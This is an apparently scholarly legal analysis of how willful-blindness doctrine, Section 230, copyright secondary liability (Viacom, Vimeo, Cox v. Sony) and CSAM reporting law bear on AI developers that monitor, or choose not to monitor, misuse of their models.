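Another test Simons mentions is whether the defendant would have gone ahead even if he had known the truth. Jewell might well have driven the car anyway. Most large AI developers could point to the accounts they have closed as evidence that they would have closed the one at issue too, so past monitoring can help a company in court. The test is less favorable to a company that avoids checking its biggest customers because it does not want to lose them.

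Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but doubts that courts apply it well. He would have them narrow it considerably or, preferably, stop using it until research shows they can apply it accurately and fairly. Kennedy thought legislatures should decide whether willful blindness counts as knowledge. Some have done so, and Simons cites a Minnesota law on environmental crimes that lets prosecutors prove knowledge with evidence that a person "took affirmative steps" to shield himself from relevant information. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI misuse, so judges wouldn't have to stretch the word "knowing".

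### No classifier, or one that the company switches off

Suppose a start-up sells software that imitates people's voices, and it spends its money on sound quality and never builds a classifier to detect scam calls. Its founders know that criminals use such software, but they don't suspect any particular customer. They are not willfully blind, because they believe only in a general risk and have not acted to avoid learning any specific fact.

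It is also unclear whether failing to build something can count as a deliberate action. Sarch would count a deliberate decision not to take reasonable steps to learn the truth. But the Supreme Court criticized the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge. The start-up's best defense is that it wasn't trying to avoid learning anything in particular, and it would have that defense even if it saved no money.

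But if a bank complains that one named customer has been imitating its branch manager, and the founders decide not to search that customer's recordings, they look like FedEx ignoring the white powder. The search does not have to be automated. Under Perrier's formula for corporate knowledge, its low cost would count against them.

Switching a classifier off after it has flagged possible misuse is riskier. Suppose the start-up now has a classifier that flags 600 recordings from a call center that pays $80,000 a month. Staff listen to 50 and find 45 are scams. The chief executive turns off the classifier for that account and tells the staff to stop listening.

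The company actually knows about the 45 scams. Willful blindness can count as knowledge of many of the other recordings, and of scams the call center goes on to commit, because the chief executive had strong reason to believe that most of the recordings were fraudulent and acted to avoid finding out. He could say that listening to recordings is expensive, but that would be hard to believe because he stopped checking only the account where staff had found fraud.

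The case would be much weaker if 45 of the 50 recordings had been harmless and he had switched off the classifier for every customer. A one-in-ten chance is not a high probability, and saving money on a poor classifier is a believable reason for switching it off. The company would still have to deal with the five scams it had found.

Courts have not settled the cases in between. Suppose half the flagged recordings turn out to be scams, spread over many customers, and the company then turns the classifier off. *Global-Tech* gives no percentage for a "high probability". Sarch thinks a suspicion of 30 or 40 per cent can be enough for willful ignorance, at least as philosophers should understand it. A court that follows Alito's wording could easily require more. The company could also argue that it never had a strong belief about any one customer, though this would be less convincing if its records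 listed the flagged accounts by name.

### Zero data retention and encrypted chat

Zero data retention terms still leave the developer with quite a lot of information. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and its *API and data retention* also allows it to store customers' data when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible CSAM.

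OpenAI also decides which customers can have the setting. Its terms for software developers make those customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies and for any reporting that the law requires of them. This clause can shift work and contractual responsibility to the customer, but it doesn't change what OpenAI itself knows. If a prosecutor could show that OpenAI strongly suspected a customer of fraud, the customer's promise to comply would be a weak defense for OpenAI.

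The developer has no such suspicion when it signs up an ordinary bank. It agrees not to keep anything the bank writes, which is very different from avoiding one incriminating conversation. It also has a good privacy reason to agree, and a commercial one. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic backed away from its 30-day storage rule after businesses complained that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. Giving in to customers who want privacy is not obviously an attempt to evade law enforcement.

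But the same arrangement can become willful blindness later. Suppose the classifiers produce serious fraud alerts about one customer every day for a month, and two of the customer's victims write to the developer. The developer could then use its exception for misuse, question the customer, or end the arrangement. If a manager forbids all three because the customer is valuable, that decision is the deliberate act, whatever the reason for the original contract. A single alert would usually not be enough, because most flags for rare crimes are false alarms.

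Courts can also stop a company from deleting data. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve for them. OpenAI's obligation to keep new logs ended that September. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

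Under the reasoning of the Supreme Court's Intel decision, storing all this text did not give OpenAI actual knowledge of every crime its users had written about. But the order shows that a company can't rely on a 30-day deletion schedule to get rid of evidence, because an unrelated lawsuit can interrupt it. A customer who wants to be sure that no court will read its conversations needs a developer that never stores them. This gives honest customers another reason to want zero data retention, so it is harder to infer guilt from a developer's decision to offer it.

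Encrypted chat goes further by preventing the operator from reading messages. In an ordinary encrypted messaging app, only the sender and recipient can read a message. A chatbot must have the decrypted text to answer, so developers need a different design. Confer, a chatbot that Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike launched in December 2025, decrypts messages inside a sealed part of the server that its operator cannot see into. A company could also run a classifier there, but it would have to decide what information, if any, the classifier could send out.

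If the company chooses this design before it has any users, it avoids learning about everyone's conversations, and its product is privacy. Kleinfeld's FedEx example fits this case well. The company would be in more trouble if an internal email said that reviewers kept finding fraud by a certain group of customers and that encryption would make the problem go away. The technical design would be the same, but a prosecutor could show that the company had a specific suspicion and decided to prevent it from being confirmed.

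### Open weights

A developer that releases open weights publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, so that other people can run it on their own computers. The developer never receives their prompts and cannot close their accounts. It therefore gives up almost all ability to monitor misuse, and cannot regain it for copies already downloaded.

The developer may be almost certain that someone will misuse the model. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. They concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high capability. Such testing gives a developer knowledge about the model, but not knowledge that a particular person is going to use it to attack a hospital.

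For this reason, willful blindness fits most open releases poorly. When the developer publishes the weights, the future attacker may not have heard of the model. The developer also has plausible reasons for publishing, such as helping researchers or competing with other companies. In August 2025, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", according to Just Security. He was speaking about digital assets, but he said the law was neutral between technologies. Prosecutors can, however, change their policies.

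A developer could still be willfully blind about the model itself. Suppose early tests strongly suggest that the model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, and an executive cancels the final test so that the company can publish on schedule without a bad result. She is avoiding a specific fact that she could have learned before the release. If a statute made it a crime to knowingly publish a model with that ability, her lack of a final test result would not protect her, and saving a week would be a weak excuse for canceling the test.

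### Companies that never come to suspect anyone

Under Global-Tech, avoiding knowledge counts as having it only if someone first believes that the incriminating fact is probably true and then avoids confirming it, so the order of events matters a lot. A company that turns off a classifier after finding fraud can meet both requirements, while one that decided years earlier never to collect the information may meet neither, even if it ends up knowing less and its customers do more harm.

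Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, is concerned about lawyers, accountants and other professionals who recklessly remain ignorant of their clients' frauds. He proposes that repeated recklessness of this kind should sometimes count as knowledge, which would go beyond the existing doctrine of willful blindness. His proposal would fit a developer that puts off an affordable check every year while complaints accumulate, but it would fit less well a developer that decided once, in good faith, to encrypt everything.

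A prosecutor might try to use a company's own publications to show what it knew. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on the misuse they have caught. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money from them. After publishing this, Anthropic could hardly say it did not know criminals might use Claude for extortion.

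But this is general knowledge, which is little evidence about any one customer. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an extortionist, and a developer has a million accounts. If the accounts are independent, the chance that at least one belongs to an extortionist is more than 99.99 per cent, but the chance that any given account does is still only 0.001 per cent. A statute that punishes knowingly helping an extortionist would normally require knowledge about an actual customer or crime, so the developer could be nearly certain that some customer is an extortionist and still not be willfully blind to any particular case. This example illustrates the majority's answer to the FedEx objection.

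A threat report becomes more useful to a prosecutor when a later customer's activity matches it. Suppose a report describes an extortion scheme, including the unusual wording of its ransom notes. Six months later, an engineer sees the same wording in another customer's traffic, and a manager tells her not to look into it. The report helps prove that the manager understood what the engineer had seen. In a negligence case, the victims could use the report even without the engineer, because it shows that the company could foresee such a crime.

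So publishing threat reports does not close the gap, and it mainly exposes the developers that monitor. They must find misuse before they can report it, and each detailed description makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not recognize the same scheme. A developer that only releases open weights will seldom have cases of its own to describe.

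## Prodigy, YouTube and Cox: what platforms risk by watching their users

Online services have had to decide how closely to watch their users since the bulletin boards of the 1990s, and American law has changed the consequences of that decision several times. In 1995 a service became liable because it moderated its users' posts. Under later copyright law, liability depended largely on whether a company knew about a particular upload. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that even this knowledge is not enough to make a company liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement.

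### Prodigy becomes a publisher

In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on Money Talk, a bulletin board on the online service Prodigy, that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel. Under libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for defamatory material it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material it sold was defamatory.

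Prodigy's competitor CompuServe had already won a similar case. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated CompuServe as the distributor of a gossip newsletter that an outside firm put online without CompuServe's review. CompuServe was not liable because it did not know about the libel and had no reason to.

Prodigy had tried harder than CompuServe to control what its users posted. It sold itself as a family service, used software to screen posts for offensive words, and let its board leaders delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, held that these efforts made it a publisher. Prodigy argued that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, more than its staff could read. Ain answered that its "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had exposed it to more liability than CompuServe. He considered the objection that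 the ruling would lead other services to stop moderating, but thought customers might pay enough for a moderated service to cover the extra risk.

This was harsher than treating each flag as evidence, because a flag concerns one user and a company can usually resolve it by taking action. Prodigy had to answer for a libel partly because it used software to screen for offensive words, though that software was not built to detect libel. The surest way for a service to avoid this liability was to stop moderating.

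### Section 230 and the chatbot's own words

Congress overturned the ruling in 1996. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a court cannot treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, soon applied the statute to a service that had been warned about posts. A prankster had posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and the advertisements listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to the company and later sued, saying it had taken too long to remove them. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the court held that Section 230 barred his claim. It reasoned that if notice created liability, a service that screened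 posts would receive notice more often and would probably stop screening.

The judges saw that holding companies liable for what they know discourages them from looking, so they made the company's knowledge irrelevant to its liability. Zeran was left to bear the harm himself, because America Online owed him nothing no matter how slowly it acted.

An AI developer may not get the same protection. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as one of its providers. In the warehouse example, the arsonist wrote the questions, but the chatbot wrote the explanation of which sprinkler valves to close. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that language models generally predict the next words of an answer rather than copy them from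 a particular source. That makes it hard for a developer to argue that someone else provided the answer.

Efforts to make a model safer may weaken the developer's position further. Developers commonly have people compare several answers to the same question, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Henderson and colleagues treat this learning from human feedback as one of the design choices relevant to immunity, and trace AI-generated speech to the training data, the training method and random variation. If a model only imitated the internet, its developer could argue, not very convincingly, that it was passing on what other people had written. Once the developer's own raters have taught the model which answers to give, the developer has plainly helped develop those answers. Training a model not to explain money laundering could therefore weaken the developer's claim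 to immunity, much as Prodigy lost its status as a distributor because of its screening.

The extra legal risk is probably small for an ordinary chatbot, because a court is likely to doubt its immunity anyway. It matters more for a product close to a search engine, which mostly quotes other people's pages. Misuse monitoring can raise the same problem when a classifier changes the model's instructions mid-conversation, because the developer then contributes even more to the answer. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and urge courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage.

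The first prominent chatbot rulings did not settle whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it does not, because such text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, but a remark at oral argument has no legal force. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot company for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let most of the claims proceed, but the company had not relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

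In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected, on ordinary libel grounds, a radio host's claim over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented. The judge found that OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not show that it knew this statement was false. Evidence that OpenAI worked harder than its competitors to reduce errors also counted in its favor, whereas Prodigy's efforts at control had counted against it. Because this is a trial court ruling, it doesn't bind other courts.

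### What YouTube and Vimeo knew about particular videos

Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property. For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives platforms a safe harbor under certain conditions, which Ochoa (2026) describes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. A site that hosts users' uploads must promptly remove infringing material once it has actual knowledge of it or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent ("red-flag knowledge"). It must also respond to takedown notices from copyright owners and have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. The statute expressly does not require it to monitor its service or look for infringement.

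Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, tested these conditions by suing YouTube over roughly 79,000 clips. Viacom had internal documents in which YouTube's staff estimated that at least three quarters of the videos people watched contained copyrighted material. In a 2006 report, Jawed Karim, one of YouTube's founders, had named shows whose clips were on the site, including *South Park* and *Family Guy*, and recommended removing the clips that were blatantly illegal.

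In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the estimates alone were not enough to strip YouTube of its protection. A company can't promptly remove an infringing clip unless it knows about that particular clip, so both kinds of knowledge have to be specific. A site has actual knowledge if it believes that a given clip infringes, and red-flag knowledge if it knows facts that would make this obvious to a reasonable person. As Ochoa explains, a rule based on general knowledge would force sites to search for infringement, which Congress had said they need not do.

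The court also held that willful blindness could count as knowledge of specific infringements. As in *Global-Tech*, this required a site to avoid confirming something it already strongly suspected, and declining to monitor was not enough by itself. Karim's report might have shown specific knowledge, so the appeals court sent the case back. The trial judge again ruled for YouTube because Viacom could not show which clips YouTube had known about, and they settled in 2014.

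Under this rule, YouTube was at risk only because Karim had found the clips in his report and some of them apparently stayed up. It would have been safe if the company had removed them all, or if he had never looked. The rule therefore gives a site that expects to fall behind on removals a reason to wait for takedown notices, although a site that expects to act on what it finds risks little by looking.

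Later rulings reduced even that danger. Record companies sued the video site Vimeo, whose staff watched some uploads, over videos that used the companies' songs. In 2016 the Second Circuit held that an employee who had watched a video containing a recognizable song did not necessarily have red-flag knowledge. The record companies also complained that Vimeo checked for infringing pictures while ignoring infringing music. The court answered that a site with no duty to monitor can check for one kind of infringement and not another without being willfully blind.

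When the case returned in 2025, the court ruled for Vimeo again. The record companies had to show that the infringement would have been obvious to an ordinary person with no special knowledge of music or copyright law. An ordinary viewer can recognize a hit song, but it is usually impossible for them to tell whether the uploader had a license or whether the law allows the use without one. The court also held that removing unwelcome types of video and promoting others did not amount to controlling infringement under the statute.

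Vimeo's defense would seldom help an AI developer whose reviewer has read about a planned crime, because a reviewer needs no legal training to see that a plan to burn down a warehouse with a guard inside is criminal. The safe harbor also covers only copyright, and its protection for hosts applies to material stored at a user's direction, which fits an uploaded video much better than an answer a chatbot composes.

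### Cox and the 163,148 notices

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Record companies led by Sony hired a firm called MarkMonitor to trace illegal music sharing to individual internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used by Cox subscribers.

Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice, suspended the connection after further notices, and considered termination after thirteen. It terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in the period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also produced messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and preferred to keep the revenue. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified.

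In an earlier case, the music publisher BMG showed that Cox had blocked a different copyright agent, Rightscorp, whose notices included settlement demands. Cox automatically deleted millions of Rightscorp's notices without anyone opening them. The Fourth Circuit ruled in 2018 that negligence was not enough and that BMG had to prove at least willful blindness. It also held that Cox could not use the safe harbor because it had not reasonably carried out a policy of terminating repeat infringers.

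In Sony's case, a jury found Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 a work. The Fourth Circuit threw out part of the verdict but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, copyright's main form of secondary liability. It held that a company commits contributory infringement if it supplies a service to someone it knows will use it to infringe.

The Supreme Court reversed in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the company induced infringement or tailored its service to it. File-sharing companies induced infringement when they promoted their software as a tool for piracy. A service is tailored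 to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and liability could not rest only on "a provider's knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it."

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability in this way. Congress had designed the safe harbor to protect internet providers from liability if they took reasonable steps against infringers. Providers that face no realistic liability anyway have no reason to take those steps. She imagined a customer telling a new provider that his previous one had cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider could sign him up without any risk.

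Thomas answered that the safe harbor only creates defenses and does not make anyone liable. The statute also provides that failing to qualify for it must not count against a company that has another defense. This is a good answer to the argument that Congress must have meant companies like Cox to be liable. It does not answer Sotomayor's point about incentives, because a company that nobody can successfully sue does not need a defense. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer do anything under the rule he proposed.

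Her objection applies best to companies that only provide internet access. Ochoa expects sites that host users' files to keep answering takedown notices, because they can also face claims for direct infringement or vicarious liability. Neither claim requires knowledge, and the safe harbor still protects against both.

### Safe to look, and safe not to

Suppose 100 customers of a company's image generator use it to sell pictures of a film studio's characters, and each customer costs the studio $50,000. Monitoring would cost the company $1 million and identify 80 of these customers. The company would close 70 of their accounts and leave ten open because of a backlog. Its total bill, including any damages, depends on the liability rule.

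| The company is liable for | If it monitors | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Infringers it knows about and keeps serving | $1.5 million | Nothing |
| No infringers, because knowledge is not enough (Cox) | $1 million | Nothing |
| Infringers that reasonable monitoring would have stopped, plus any it knows about and keeps serving | $1.5 million | Up to $4 million |

Under the *Cox* rule, a company that monitors would no longer owe $500,000 for the ten accounts it left open. But the rule gives the company no legal reason to spend the $1 million, because doing nothing is just as safe and costs less. The figures simplify the older law, under which some companies that did not look might have been liable for willful blindness or under a "should have known" standard. They also leave out other reasons to monitor, such as keeping paying customers and avoiding bad publicity.

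The rule does remove one reason for providers to avoid reading infringement notices. Before the decision, a provider might have preferred to delete them unread, as Cox did with Rightscorp's, but now it can read every notice and still leave the accounts open.

In April 2025, according to the National Law Review, a federal court let the *New York Times* pursue a claim against OpenAI and Microsoft over infringement by their users. The court found that the companies "at a minimum had reason to investigate" because of widely publicized examples, the newspaper's own warnings and statements about disagreements inside OpenAI. That December, Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) allowed a similar claim by Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and PCMag, and repeated that a plaintiff need not show knowledge of specific infringements. Under that standard, OpenAI could not have protected itself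 by choosing not to monitor its users.

After the *Cox* decision, the publishers gave up these claims. In August 2026 Stein dismissed the newspapers' version with prejudice, so they cannot bring it again (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). He also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories against Microsoft. Because the publishers did not defend the old claims, his orders give little guidance on how far *Cox* protects chatbots. But for this kind of claim, *Cox* removed both the legal risk of knowing about infringement and the pressure to investigate it.

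Even in copyright, platforms still have some legal reasons to police their users. Thomas noted that Cox had discouraged infringement with its warnings and suspensions, and six days later a California judge used that remark to distinguish *Cox* from a photographer's suit against Twitter. The photographer alleged that Twitter did nothing about more than 100 takedown notices he had sent, and the judge let his claims proceed. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes the ruling and concludes that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement. "Willful blindness" describes the case poorly, because the notices had allegedly given Twitter the facts, and the ruling is hard to reconcile with Thomas's statement about knowledge and insufficient action. If other courts follow it, companies will have a reason to run an enforcement program, though Cox's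 32 terminations suggest that it need not be strict.

A failure to filter can also support other evidence of bad intent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court counted against two file-sharing companies their lack of filters, their pursuit of users of Napster, an earlier piracy service, and their reliance on advertising revenue that grew with use. The Court said the lack of filters would not have been enough alone.

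Plaintiffs can also sue over one tool within a larger product. Authors suing the chipmaker NVIDIA alleged that it gave customers scripts whose only purpose was to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. The judge let the claim proceed because the scripts, unlike NVIDIA's general AI software, plausibly had no lawful use. Such a claim depends on what the company built, so monitoring its customers would make little difference.

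Vicarious liability gives a company a stronger reason to look. It applies when a company has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement, whether or not it knows about it. In 2001 an appeals court said the music service Napster could be vicariously liable for failing to patrol its system when it was able to. An AI developer that can close accounts has at least some ability to supervise, so the argument would be mostly about profit. Cox won on this point in the Fourth Circuit because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A developer that charges per image or per word earns money from every infringing use, which looks more like direct profit. But the Fourth Circuit was not persuaded by evidence that some repeat infringers paid Cox more for extra data, since lawful streaming uses data too.

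Film studios are pressing this theory against Midjourney, which makes an image generator. In July 2026 Midjourney relied on *Cox* in a motion for judgment on Disney's contributory claim, according to the same copyright blog's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) summarizes the studios' reply that the motion ignored vicarious liability and that they had also alleged inducement. In May a judge had let both direct and secondary claims proceed against MiniMax, the Chinese maker of a video generator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). Direct claims matter especially to AI companies because, if a court decides that the company itself made the infringing copy, what it knew about the user is irrelevant.

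### Beyond copyright

*Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, so it does not automatically change other laws about helping wrongdoers. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to win suits over users' infringement against AI companies and online marketplaces as well as internet providers. Congress could reverse this by defining secondary liability itself, or by making some of the safe harbor's conditions mandatory. Band's *Cox v. Sony* (2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, thought Congress might need to correct the decision.

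Trademark law still has a rule close to the one the Court rejected. Since 1982, a supplier has been liable if it continues to supply someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa predicts that defendants will use *Cox* to attack this standard and that appeals courts will divide over it. Until such an attack succeeds, an online shop can't safely ignore a credible complaint about counterfeit handbags. Under the European Union's platform rules, a host's protection also still depends partly on what it knows.

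*Cox* fits a wider pattern in how the Supreme Court treats companies whose customers commit crimes. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an ISIS gunman's attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money and had not done enough to remove its accounts. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. They had given ISIS no special treatment on services open to almost anyone, and the family had not tied those services closely enough to the attack. Two years later the Court rejected Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

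These cases protect a developer that has only general knowledge of misuse, but they protect it less well once a reviewer has identified a criminal. In her *Cox* opinion, Sotomayor gives the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. Aiding-and-abetting law can treat the supplier as intending the shooting. She thought Cox was different because a notice identified only an internet connection, and Cox could not tell which member of a household had downloaded the music. An AI developer can usually see the account and everything its user typed. If a reviewer reads a customer's plan for extortion and a manager lets the model go on writing the ransom notes, the developer is helping an individual it knows is a criminal. A court could still demand proof that the developer wanted the crime to succeed, but the court could not dismiss the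 case simply by comparing the developer to an internet provider.

Neither *Cox* nor *Taamneh* settles whether a developer was negligent. Both cases concern whether a company took part in someone else's wrongdoing, whereas negligence concerns the company's own carelessness, regardless of what it knew about the criminal. State law also governs most negligence claims over injuries, and the Supreme Court cannot change that law by interpreting a federal copyright statute.

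*Taamneh* does give developers one useful argument. Thomas, who wrote that opinion too, said the family had identified no duty requiring communications companies to cut off customers after discovering that they were using the service for illicit ends. He accepted that such a duty might exist in some situations. People injured by users whose accounts OpenAI had flagged are already asking courts to recognize such a duty for AI developers. The courts will also have to decide whether the duty includes reasonable monitoring or begins only once a developer has identified a dangerous user, which would again give developers a reason not to look.

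## Child abuse images: a duty to report without a duty to search

Federal law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they find it, but does not require them to look for it. In 2023, Meta filed more than 30 million reports, while Apple filed 267.

### What the statute requires

*Reporting requirements of providers*, Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, applies when a provider of online communication or storage has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of the laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The provider must then send a report to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit that Congress has made the national clearinghouse, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports to the police.

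A provider must report once it knows the facts, even if it is not certain that they amount to a crime. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means persuading a child into sexual activity. If the facts suggest only that someone is planning a CSAM offense, the provider may report them but does not have to. It can also decide how much to include in a report, including whether to identify the user. After filing a report, it must preserve the contents for a year.

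A provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report faces a fine that depends on the provider's size. Congress sharply raised the maximum fines in 2024 from $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

| Maximum fine | 100 million or more monthly users | Fewer than 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| First failure to report | $850,000 | $600,000 |
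| Each later failure | $1 million | $850,000 |

According to NCMEC's *Brief of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children*, filed in the Supreme Court in March 2026, nobody has ever brought an enforcement action against a platform for failing to report, so these fines have never been imposed.

Section 2258A also says that it does not require a provider to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations. A company that never scans can therefore comply by reporting only the violations it learns about in other ways, such as through a parent's complaint. A company that finds more images has more to report. It also cannot safely leave those images online once it knows what they show, because knowingly possessing or distributing CSAM is a crime.

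In return, the law protects companies that report. Under *Title 18, §2258B* of the U.S. Code, nobody can sue or prosecute a provider over how it carries out its reporting and preservation duties, with a few exceptions. A provider loses this protection if it engages in intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice, recklessly disregards a substantial risk of physical injury without legal justification, or acts for a purpose unrelated to those duties. Ordinary carelessness is not an exception, so a provider that carelessly reports an innocent customer is normally safe. The section does not protect a provider that fails to report at all.

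### Two reports about one Verizon customer

A Florida lawsuit tested how far that protection extends when a report is wrong. In *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit*, the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn describes the case of a man named Lawshe, who kept legal adult pornography in Verizon's cloud. Verizon's contractor, Synchronoss, compared customers' files with lists of hashes supplied by NCMEC and others. Two of Lawshe's images matched. NCMEC had tagged one as "apparent" CSAM and the other as "unconfirmed".

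Synchronoss reported both images automatically. In the second report, it said that it had viewed the entire image and that the image showed a prepubescent child. According to Lawshe, this was false, and anyone who had glanced at either picture would have seen an adult. Police arrested him based on the second report, though he later got the charges dropped. He sued both companies for defamation and for violating the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' files.

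In February 2025 a federal judge ruled for the companies on the first report but let Lawshe's claims over the second continue. The immunity covered the first report because a match with "apparent" CSAM triggered the duty to report. The second report relied on a match with an "unconfirmed" image, which did not trigger that duty because it showed only that someone at NCMEC had been unable to tell whether the image was CSAM. The judge also thought that falsely claiming to have viewed the image could amount to actual malice.

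The judge held that the companies knew enough about the first image to have a duty to report it, even though no employee had looked at it. That ruling bears on whether a classifier's score that nobody read could also count as knowledge. But a hash match links the customer's file to one that people have already examined, and NCMEC's staff confirm an image at least three times before sharing its hash as CSAM. A classifier that flags a conversation as likely violence is making an estimate about text that nobody may ever have seen. A court could therefore accept a hash match as knowledge and still reject a classifier's score.

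The ruling no longer has legal force. The parties settled in January 2026, and the judge vacated the order in February at their request. Pfefferkorn welcomed this. She had warned that if users could challenge individual reports in court, providers might stop looking for CSAM, since the law does not require them to look. Her worry is fair, though she found only two earlier lawsuits in which users had tested the immunity, and both had failed. She also acknowledges the opposite problem, that providers have a reason to report anything doubtful and leave the police to assess it, because they can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting carelessly.

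### Why the law leaves searching to companies

The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government. It does not apply to a private company that searches files on its own initiative, and the police can generally use what the company finds. That changes if the government requires the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that private railroads were acting for the government when they carried out drug tests that federal rules required. A provider that scanned accounts because a statute required it would probably also be acting for the government. It would be searching millions of accounts without a warrant, and defendants could ask judges to exclude the images from their trials.

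Section 2258A avoids this by letting each provider decide whether to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit treated Google's hash-matching as a private search, partly because federal law had not compelled it. Police would need a warrant to do the same search themselves. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia quotes an appeals court's recent holding that Americans have a reasonable expectation of privacy in files they keep in cloud storage.

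Appeals courts disagree about what the police may do with a match that no employee has checked. The Sixth Circuit held that a detective did not need a warrant to open files Google had matched, because the match made it almost certain what they showed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the police needed a warrant because nobody at Google had looked at the files. So in California, where Google and the largest AI developers are based, an employee who opens a suspicious file makes it easier for the police to act quickly, but also removes any doubt that her employer knows what is in it.

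NCMEC told the Supreme Court that Congress could require platforms to try to detect CSAM. Pfefferkorn thinks such a requirement would be unconstitutional. She has the stronger argument if the law's main purpose is to collect evidence for prosecutions, since the Supreme Court upheld the railroads' drug tests as reasonable because their purpose was to prevent accidents. Prosecutors might still be able to use some evidence gathered under a scanning law that a court later struck down, because the Supreme Court has sometimes let police rely in good faith on such statutes. That would not help them for long after the ruling.

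A duty to scan AI conversations would be harder to defend. A hash search reveals only whether a file matches a known illegal image, so its supporters can compare it to a drug-sniffing dog, which the Supreme Court has allowed police to walk around a lawfully stopped car. A classifier for planned violence has to process everything a user writes, including questions about illness or divorce, and most of its flags may be false alarms. If Congress required developers to run such classifiers and send the results to the police, the arsonist in the warehouse example could ask a judge to exclude his messages from evidence. He would first have to persuade the court that a conversation with a chatbot is as private as a file in cloud storage.

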